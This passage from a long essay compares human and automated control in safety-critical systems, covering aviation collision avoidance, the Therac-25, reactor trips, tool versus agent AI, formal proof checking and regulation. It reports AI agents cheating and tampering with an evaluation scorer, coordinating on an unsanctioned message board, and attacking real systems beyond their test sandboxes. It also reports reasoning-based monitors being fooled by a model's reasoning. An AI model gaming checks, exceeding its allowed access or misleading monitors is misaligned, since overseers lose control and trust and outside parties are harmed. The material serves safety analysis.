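The rules in force didn't make clear whether TCAS or the controller took priority. International guidance left pilots free to use their "best judgement", while a warning never to manoeuvre against TCAS was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but also described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The manufacturer of TCAS called it a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller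 came first.

The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode without the visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. His main telephone lines were also down, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger, tried 11 times to call him without success. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and he received no information about what TCAS had instructed. TCAS had no information about his order, but it had the altitude of both aircraft and the distance between them, and it recalculated the danger every second.

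The pilot in command had about 36 seconds to choose. Neither crew could judge the other aircraft's path by eye in the dark. The BFU concluded that he had no better basis for a decision than TCAS, but it found his choice to follow the controller understandable because the controller's order was urgent and repeated. He had learned about TCAS in a classroom, never in a simulator, and may not have realized that the other aircraft was probably receiving the opposite instruction.

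Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. It happened because there were two authorities and the two crews ranked them differently. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below where they started, so if either had stayed level, the other would have passed that far beneath it.

TCAS gave the right instructions, but it failed to recover from the disagreement. It could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the device less. Both aircraft were descending, less than 100 feet apart in height, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. A later version of the software improved this part of the logic.

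Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. It later recommended that TCAS also send its instructions to controllers automatically. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot's website Code7700, notes that international rules now give TCAS instructions priority over the controller's.

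### When the aircraft takes over

TCAS gives an instruction that a pilot has to carry out, whereas the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself. It compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain and takes over if a crash is imminent, as it did for the unconscious F-16 student over Arizona.

*Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s saved since September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system had saved four pilots by the summer of 2016.

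The Air Force wanted Auto GCAS because flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Two pilots died this way in late 2014, as the Air Force was starting to install the system. One became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other lost his bearings while coming in to land, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, says it can prevent 98% of such crashes. A count of saves can't confirm that figure or show how often the system takes over unnecessarily.

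The Air Force avoided most disagreements between pilots and its ground-collision avoidance system by making the system act late. Air Combat Command says it should activate only when it must to prevent a collision. A pilot who knows where the ground is will nearly always have pulled up before then, so a pilot who hasn't is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Defence Blog notes that the system also has a pilot override, so the few who are flying low on purpose can still overrule it.

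Auto GCAS and MCAS both move an aircraft's controls against the pilot's wishes, but their mistakes have different consequences. An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS is usually harmless, unless another aircraft is just above. MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground, so a mistake at low altitude was deadly. It also repeated the mistake for as long as it received a false sensor reading.

The Air Force has since added Auto GCAS to the F-35. It is also combining Auto GCAS, which relies on a terrain map and can't prevent collisions between aircraft, with a system that can.

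### A machine that let operators continue

The Therac-25, introduced in 1982, treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. An earlier model had hardware interlocks, physical devices that shut off the beam if the machine was set up incorrectly. The Therac-25 left out many of these and relied on software instead. It gave six patients massive overdoses, three of them fatal.

For X-ray treatment, the machine fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could leave the strong beam on after the target had moved out of the way. The earlier model's software had a related fault, but its interlocks shut that machine down before it could harm anyone.

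When the Therac-25 detected a problem, it stopped and displayed an error message, and the operator could continue by pressing P. Military Times reports that operators did this dozens or even hundreds of times a day, because the messages were common and rarely meant anything. In Texas in 1986, a machine displayed "Malfunction 54" after an overdose and recorded that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator, who couldn't see or hear the patient because the camera and intercom weren't working, pressed P, and the machine fired again.

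The overdose took about a second, too fast for anyone to react, but the operator could have taken as long as she liked before pressing P. The software's dose reading was wrong, and she had nothing to check it against. The manufacturer later added independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

The stop was the only part of this arrangement that worked, but the operator could cancel it with a single key. People learn to cancel the stops when a machine often stops for no good reason. Fewer false alarms would have made the stop more useful, and so would a rule against restarting the beam until someone had found the cause.

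### When stopping is safe

Closing the feed to the chemical reactor is safe because it removes the source of the danger, and the 10-bar limit leaves a margin for the reactant already in the vessel. The plant can then stay shut down for a week while engineers find out whether the alarm was real, though a needless stop loses some production.

An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by stopping it. Without engines it has to come down, and without control it may not reach a runway. Switching off an autopilot hands control to a pilot, who may have only seconds to work out what is wrong. The two aircraft over Überlingen would have collided even if both had carried on as before.

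Asking whether each function has a safe state is more accurate than asking whether the whole machine does. The 737 MAX could not stop in the air, but it could fly without MCAS, so switching MCAS off was safe if the pilots did it early enough. A reactor also has functions that should keep running. Cutting the power to the whole plant would close the feed valve but might also stop the cooling pump while the mixture was still hot.

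| Case | Time to decide | Basis for the logical system's action | Was it safe not to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Minutes | Satellites of one type | Yes, while leaders were willing to wait |
| 737 MAX | Seconds for each push | One sensor | Yes |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds | Data from both aircraft | No |
| Auto GCAS | A few seconds | Flight path and terrain map | No |
| Therac-25 | No limit before pressing P | Faulty software | Yes, with the beam off |

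The usual argument for giving a logical system the last word is that decisions must be made quickly, but these cases only partly support it. Speed helps when the system's measurements are good, as they were over Überlingen, but it leaves people less time to correct mistakes caused by bad ones. MCAS, for example, acted wrongly and faster than the pilots could understand what it was doing.

Holding back was the safe choice in all three cases where the logical system was wrong, and would have been fatal in both cases where it was right. Five famous cases are too few to prove a rule, and people remember them because they were dramatic, but there is a good reason for the pattern. When waiting is safe, somebody can look for a second source of evidence before acting. Otherwise, the decision has to rest on what the instruments show at that moment, and a machine can usually read them faster than a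 person.

### Letting either side stop the feed

When a function has a safe state, nobody needs to choose between the person and the logical system. Both can be allowed to stop the function, with neither able to cancel the other's stop. At the reactor, the operator could close the feed at 8 bar because of a strange smell, and the trip would close it at 10 bar whatever the operator thought. Restarting would require both a normal pressure reading and a person's approval.

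If the reactor has one emergency every two years and its trip fails 0.5% of the time, the plant can expect an accident every 400 years. If the operator can cancel a trip and wrongly does so in 5% of real emergencies, perhaps because the last few alarms were false, the expected rate rises to 0.5 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05), or about 0.027 accidents a year, which is one every 37 years. If the operator can start a shutdown but not cancel one, and shuts the reactor down half the times the trip fails, the expected interval is 800 years.

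Letting either people or the logical system shut down a plant causes more needless shutdowns, because either can make a mistake. This tradeoff is reasonable at a chemical plant but would be a bad one for a hospital ventilator, where stopping is the danger.

### Choosing a winner in advance

When no safe state exists, someone has to decide in advance whether the person or the system prevails, and everyone exposed to the danger has to follow the same rule. The Tupolev's pilot had a few seconds to choose between the controller and TCAS, and he didn't know that the Boeing's crew had made the opposite choice.

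Dobbe takes four conditions from safety engineering that are a useful test of both human and automatic controllers. A controller needs a clear goal, the power to act, a way to observe the situation, and a correct model of how the process behaves. A human controller also needs to understand the automation. The Tupolev's pilot had the power to act but didn't seem to understand that TCAS coordinates its instructions. The 737 MAX pilots could not have a correct model of MCAS because they had never heard of it. MCAS itself could not observe the situation reliably, because with one sensor it could not distinguish a high nose from a broken instrument.

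People have the strongest case for overriding a system when its designers didn't foresee the situation. Petrov could ask why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, which the computer's checks didn't cover. But an operator can't always tell an unforeseen situation from an ordinary one, and the feeling that "this time is different" also leads people to ignore correct alarms. Disagreement between independent sensors is a more reliable sign than that feeling. The redesigned MCAS switches itself off when its sensors disagree, and the pilots then have to fly without it.

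Ground collision is a much narrower problem. The designers of Auto GCAS could define it precisely and measure it with instruments, and the pilot may be unable to respond. These are good reasons to let the system act first. The pilot's override is still worth keeping in case the map is wrong or the system malfunctions, though it only helps if the pilot is conscious and has time to use it.

Even a clear ranking needs exceptions. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS, because a pilot who climbs to avoid another aircraft can still stall, and one who descends can hit the ground. The BFU's recommended rule lets pilots refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft, but never lets them manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A pilot who can't safely follow an instruction to climb may therefore stay level, but may not descend into the space TCAS has assigned to the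 other aircraft.

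## Whether content and problem-solving can be kept apart from control

The choice between a person and a logical system determines only which one gives the final command. AI may have shaped that command much earlier, because the proposal lets it draft the manual an operator follows, the code a logical system runs and the diagnosis behind a repair. Such work is harmless until somebody acts on it, which is the proposal's premise, but this protects people only if a person or a system would catch a mistake before then.

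### Advice that people follow as a matter of course

Suppose the reactor's learned model only displays a feed rate, and the operator types it in. If the operator enters every rate displayed, the pressure will behave as it would if the model controlled the valve directly, apart from a delay of a few seconds, though the plant's paperwork would still describe the model as decision support.

How often an operator rejects advice doesn't show whether the operator is really deciding. An operator who rejects one recommended feed rate in 20 at random will stop only one dangerous rate in 20. The operator has to reject the bad advice in particular, and automation bias makes that less likely, whether the advice concerns a feed rate, a missile warning or a target.

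Documents can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a language model drafts the maintenance manual and gives the trip setting as 100 bar instead of 10. A technician who correctly follows the manual will enter 100. If the company uses the same manual for 400 reactors, the error disables the trip at all of them. An engineer could catch it in a minute by comparing the manual with the original design, but only if someone has made that comparison part of the engineer's job.

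### AI-written code in safety systems

An AI-written program is an awkward case for the proposal. No person wrote its rules, but the finished program stays the same until somebody changes it, and an engineer can read every line. For the reactor's trip, it hardly matters who wrote the program, because a technician can test it completely.

Larger programs involve many more choices, and AI now makes a lot of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

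In a safety system, the choice of how to carry out an instruction can be dangerous. An engineer might ask for a program that closes the feed when two of three sensors read 10 bar or more, without saying what should happen if a sensor goes dead. The code could count a dead sensor as reading zero or as reading high and still do what the engineer asked. In the first case, the feed closes only if both remaining sensors read 10 bar or more, while in the second, one is enough.

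The most prominent recent reports of AI-assisted changes causing trouble concern Amazon, which disputes much of the story. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal note about a "trend of incidents" in Amazon's online retail business. Ars Technica (2026), which carried the report under the headline *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, says the note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and uses of AI without fully established safeguards. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that a senior vice president reportedly planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it doesn't require such a sign-off.

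Tech Brew (2026) describes another Financial Times report, about a 13-hour outage in December at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon's coding agent Kiro had reportedly deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed the outage on people rather than on the AI.

These disputed accounts can't show how often AI-written code fails, and a broken shopping site is far less dangerous than a burst reactor. But if Amazon is right that AI contributed to an incident without writing any of the code, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented it.

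Sign-off also takes time that senior engineers may not have. An engineer with five hours a day for reviews can spend 30 minutes on each of ten changes. If AI tools raise the number of changes to 40, each gets seven and a half minutes, which may not be enough to notice how the code handles a failed sensor.

### AI agents that solve problems by acting

The proposal also lets AI solve problems, but an agent often solves a problem by changing something. Suppose the plant's managers ask an agent to make the reactor trip less often. The agent might usefully report that deposits in the jacket have weakened the cooling. But if it can change the trip's settings, it can also prevent most of the trips by raising the pressure limit from 10 bar to 14, which is too high to keep the vessel from bursting.

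In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took a similar shortcut on a much larger scale. During a test of their hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to an extract from their report, beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

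Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigation covered one week in July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

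Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September 2026. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve hidden information from a practice target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it concluded they were real and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after failing to abort its task.

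The companies had intended all of these exercises as tests, but network connections remained open. OpenAI's agents each had their own sandbox but could exchange messages through a shared internal service. At Anthropic, only the instructions separated the exercise from the outside world.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems they mistook for part of the simulation. It later concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's attempt with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

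In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better training seems to have helped, but a plant couldn't rely on a barrier with that failure rate. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Tool AI and its critics

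People were arguing about whether AI should act at all long before agents could do any of this. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI, which would inform people and let them act. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver choose.

Karnofsky described the difference between tools and agents as a single step. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool then presents the result to its user, whereas an agent carries the action out. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and that a tool would have no reason to trick anybody.

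According to a comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion of his proposal, a tool should also choose its answer separately from how it presents it. A feed adviser that picks the wording most likely to make the operator accept its rate is already close to an agent, even if it only displays text.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful, partly because they are faster. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, improving the machine can at most double the speed of the whole process. Suppose the reactor model calculates a rate in a tenth of a second and the operator takes 30 seconds to approve it. Removing the operator would make each decision about 300 times faster.

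Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect. A model that can adjust the reactor's feed and watch the temperature will learn things that aren't in the old records, though an engineer might not want it to experiment on a live reactor. Gwern reasons that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can limit itself to giving advice, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. This argument is about performance, and an agent that does better on average can still cause accidents that a tool with no connection to the valve could not.

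Advice can also lead to autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI tool asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it to carry out the plan, because it is one of the most capable resources the owner has. If the owner follows that advice, the tool becomes an agent.

Gwern was right about the market. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says AI companies are trying to make their models act more independently because users want this, and argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them more agent-like anyway. But Gwern's economic argument predicts what people will choose if nothing stops them, and Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

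Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting are separable. The same language model can answer a question in a chat window or, with the right tools attached, run commands on a server. But the separation is easy to undo, since attaching the tools may take only a change of settings.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and several colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of tool AI, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so the system could report several possible explanations with a probability for each instead of one confident answer.

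Karnofsky's tool differs from an agent mainly after the calculation, when it reports the result to a person instead of acting on it. Bengio and his colleagues also want to change the training, because they think training AI to imitate or please people can give it goals nobody intended. A system that only estimates what is true would be less likely to distort its answers, but people could still follow its mistaken predictions as readily as any other advice.

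They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability were too high. At the reactor, it might estimate that a new feed rate has a one-in-500 chance of bursting the vessel, but somebody would still have to decide what chance is acceptable.

The guardrail is itself a learned model, so anyone who wants AI kept out of safety-critical decisions entirely would have to reject it. Someone less strict could accept it at the reactor, where blocking a change is usually safe, as long as the trip stayed in place in case the guardrail's estimate was wrong.

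### AI writes the proof and a small program checks it

The best working example of separation comes from software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a software verification company. This kind of task used to take experts years.

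RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, into precise specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the fixed version.

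One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only on inputs of about 64 megabytes, and nobody could test every possible file of that size.

A typical proof in the project runs to about 600,000 lines, which would take a person 150 eight-hour days to read at 500 lines an hour. Nobody has to read it, because each step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, and Rocq checks every step. If Claude makes a mistake at step 4,000, Rocq rejects the proof and Claude tries again, which takes some extra computer time. This is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks it doesn't matter if models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs.

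Letting an AI keep trying would be a bad idea if the checker were less reliable. Suppose a human reviewer accepts one in every 100 bad proofs. If the AI submits 100 bad proofs, each with different mistakes, there is a 63% chance that the reviewer accepts at least one.

The same arrangement works for proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, and Lean's developers confirmed it the next day by running their checker.

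Checkers are programs too, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another well-known problem about whole numbers. It relied on a bug in the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report, according to skybrian's excerpts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

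Running a second checker written by different people makes a bad proof less likely to get through by accident, but it is weaker protection against somebody who is looking for flaws. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* says that another checker, nanoda, did not have the kernel's bug, but that Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda.

### Proving the wrong thing

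A checker confirms only that a program meets its specification, which may not capture what people need. Suppose AI proves that the reactor's control program closes the valve whenever the pressure sensor reads 10 bar or more. If the sensor sticks at a lower reading, the vessel can still burst even though the proof is correct. A specification can also leave out something obvious. If it requires only that an image decoder never crash, a decoder that returns a blank picture for every file can meet it.

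Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people start using an application. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. In the Anthropic and Theorem project, Claude wrote both the specifications and the proofs. Rocq could check only the proofs, so an error in a specification could have survived unless somebody compared the specification with the purpose of the code.

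A recent experiment suggests that finding bugs depends heavily on having the right rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on source code containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that when the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs if it had to work out the rule itself, and all 21 if the researchers supplied it. The supplied rule also showed the model what kind of mistake to look for, which may explain part of the improvement. With a different method, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being given the rules.

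A proof also assumes that everything underneath the program works. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, supporting software that the program needs to run but the proof did not cover. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries apply to compiled machine code, which leaves less room for this sort of error. But they cover only programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a mathematical model of Linux.

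### When separation works

Keeping AI's output apart from control works best when the output takes much less work to check than to produce, as with formal proofs and the reactor's trip program. It works less well for a report from a car's camera system that no child is in the road, because checking the report means looking for a child again.

The checker must also be independent of the AI whose work it checks. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main cases from the four incidents. Monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the case involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught such behaviour reliably. The reactor's checker should therefore calculate how a proposed feed rate would affect the pressure, whatever reasons the model gives for it. The AI must also be unable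 to change the checker or its specification, because OpenAI's agents spent days working to fool the program that scored them.

Finally, the output must be able to take effect only through the checker. For the trip's program, a company could arrange this fairly easily. AI would write the program on a computer with no connection to the plant, and a separate checker would test it against a one-page specification that the engineers had read. The trip would accept only the version that passed. Restricting the output this way is much harder for an agent with access to email, a maintenance laptop and the plant's network. Somebody would have to find every route from the agent to the valve, including any employee who might carry out its emailed instructions, and look again whenever the agent got a new tool.

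## How civil safety rules divide control

A plant's owner rarely decides alone how much control an AI system may have. Governments, aviation authorities and standards bodies publish rules or advice on this, and AI developers add their own conditions. Very few of these organizations ban learned models from dangerous work altogether. Most want a person in charge of the model, and the advice for industrial plants also recommends a fallback, which could be a logical system.

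### Advice for industrial plants

On December 3, 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies, including British, Canadian and German ones, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that run physical equipment, such as dams, water works and factories. The guidance's strictest line is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and that a made-up answer could mislead an operator.

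The words "AI such as" make it unclear whether the agencies mean only language models or every learned model. Their table of established and potential uses helps to answer this. It follows the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into layers, from the machinery up to the office:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models |
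| 1 | Controllers for one process or machine | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervision of one process | Spotting early signs of a fault and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions |
| 4 and 5 | Business computers | Language models and agents that improve office work or analyse exported data |

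Keeping equipment in a known safe state is a safety decision by most definitions, and the agencies' table lists it as a job for a small learned model at level 1. Their strict rule would contradict that table if it covered every learned model. They probably mean it to cover language models and similar systems, which they place mainly in the business layers. If so, the guidance doesn't rule out the small network that sets the reactor's feed.

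It does recommend safeguards for that network. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, and the owner should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before that happens. At the reactor, this would mean keeping the old feed controller installed and working.

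The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A model that only receives copies of the readings can advise the operator but cannot directly control a valve.

The agencies say that human oversight catches errors and keeps operators trained for emergencies. The experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt that it catches errors. Its value as training is also doubtful, since approving a model's decisions gives little practice in making them, and the agencies themselves warn that relying on AI can erode manual skills. Their advice that owners compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems is more useful.

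Their worked example is an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they list for a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be much more dangerous, and an owner who copied the example would leave that risk out of the assessment.

The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law, so an owner who ignores it commits a violation only if doing so breaks another safety rule.

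### What counts as a safety component in European law

The European Union's AI Act is binding and places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in a product that European law requires an outside body to assess, such as a lift or a medical device. The same applies to safety components in listed infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

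The EU narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance, with no bearing on safety, doesn't qualify. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its maker intended.

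The reactor's learned model is there to make more product, so it could be a safety component only under the part of the definition about failure. If the model fails, the vessel could burst, which suggests that it qualifies. The trip is meant to close the feed before that happens, but it sometimes fails, so it reduces the danger without removing it. The definition doesn't specify whether to take such protections into account when judging a component. If they don't count, almost any controller on a dangerous machine is a safety component.

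A learned model can be used as a safety component, but its maker must manage the system's risks, document it, control the quality of its training data and design it for human oversight. A company could even propose a learned model as the trip itself, which would be far bolder than connecting one to the feed.

### Article 14 and the new dates

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

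- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The reactor's model could adjust the feed hundreds of times an hour while an operator watched, as long as the operator could really understand and stop it. The Act therefore allows AI to act within limits, but requires a person to oversee it. A logical backup is only one way a maker may meet a separate requirement for robustness.

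Laws rarely mention automation bias by name, but awareness of the bias was only a partial remedy in Skitka's experiments. The stop button also depends on the machine having a safe state, as a reactor's feed does but an aircraft in flight does not.

None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation delayed the duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for AI on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes infrastructure. For AI in regulated products, it delayed them from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Legislators did this mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will assess these systems.

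The duties don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that sells one unit in July 2028 can keep selling identical units for years. A significant design change would end the exemption even if it made the product safer, so some manufacturers may put off improvements.

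The regulation also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then need only a single assessment to cover both a machine and its AI component. Aviation works in a similar way, so the aviation authority's rules matter more for aircraft than the Act does.

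### Levels of AI in aviation

In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorted AI into three levels according to who makes and carries out the decisions. EASA has since added a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Equivalent at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | The person decides and acts, with AI supplying information or suggestions | The model displays a feed rate |
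| 2A and 2B | AI can decide and act, but the person oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable | The model sets the feed while the operator watches |
| 3A | AI decides and acts while a person monitors from a distance | The model sets the feed and somebody at another site watches |
| 3B | AI decides and acts unsupervised | The model sets the feed and nobody watches |

These levels measure only how much authority people keep. With nobody watching, the reactor would be at Level 3B with or without a trip, even though a trip greatly reduces the number of accidents.

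EASA uses a separate scale for the danger a failure would pose. Aviation engineers give each part of an aircraft system an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The more serious the possible failure, the more evidence the developer must provide. In its 2024 paper, EASA says it will at first accept no learned component at level A or B, and none that learned from unlabelled data above level D. It attributes these limits to a lack of experience and plans to revisit them.

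This is the clearest exclusion in these civil rules, and it depends on the consequences of failure rather than on how much the AI does by itself. It would exclude a model that only advises the pilot if a wrong answer could be catastrophic, but it could allow a model that acts automatically if its mistakes were minor.

Most of the framework is still guidance or a proposal. EASA published draft specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect them to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA released exploratory draft guidance on Level 3 and took comments on it until August.

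Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* reports that, according to EASA, the 2025 proposal also forbids safety-related systems to learn while in service. Developers would have to retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a documented process. This solves part of the testing problem, because the model in the aircraft remains the one engineers tested. In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or Level 3B before 2050.

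In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests asking applicants whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong. The role of the operator who has 40 seconds to save the reactor would fail that test. EASA also says that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if something independent fully verifies everything it produces, but that the tool itself must qualify if people rely on its output unchecked for a safety-related task. Under that rule, AI could much more easily be used to write a proof that Rocq checks than a maintenance manual that nobody checks before use.

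### Sorting AI by role and by evidence

Standards for functional safety, the field that covers devices such as the reactor's trip, take both the AI's job and the available evidence into account. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It divides these roles into usage levels, which the reactor can illustrate:

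| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A learned model replaces the trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model checks the trip's sensors for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A language model drafts the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | The model sets the feed, and its mistakes make the trip act more often |
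| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety system | A model forecasts sales |

The report then puts the technology into one of three classes. For Class I, engineers can use existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For Class III, no known set of methods fills the gap.

The proposal to keep AI out would remove a level C model only if read strictly. Under TR 5469, whether to keep it depends partly on the kind of model. A three-input network that engineers can test exhaustively has a good chance of reaching Class I or II, while a large language model in the same role would probably be in Class III.

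TR 5469 provides information and sets no requirements. A successor, TS 22440, keeps the same three roles. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part of TS 22440 as guidance that also covers how security threats can make an AI system unsafe. The series is for developers who are putting AI into safety functions, so engineers clearly aren't expected to keep AI out of them.

### Developers' own conditions

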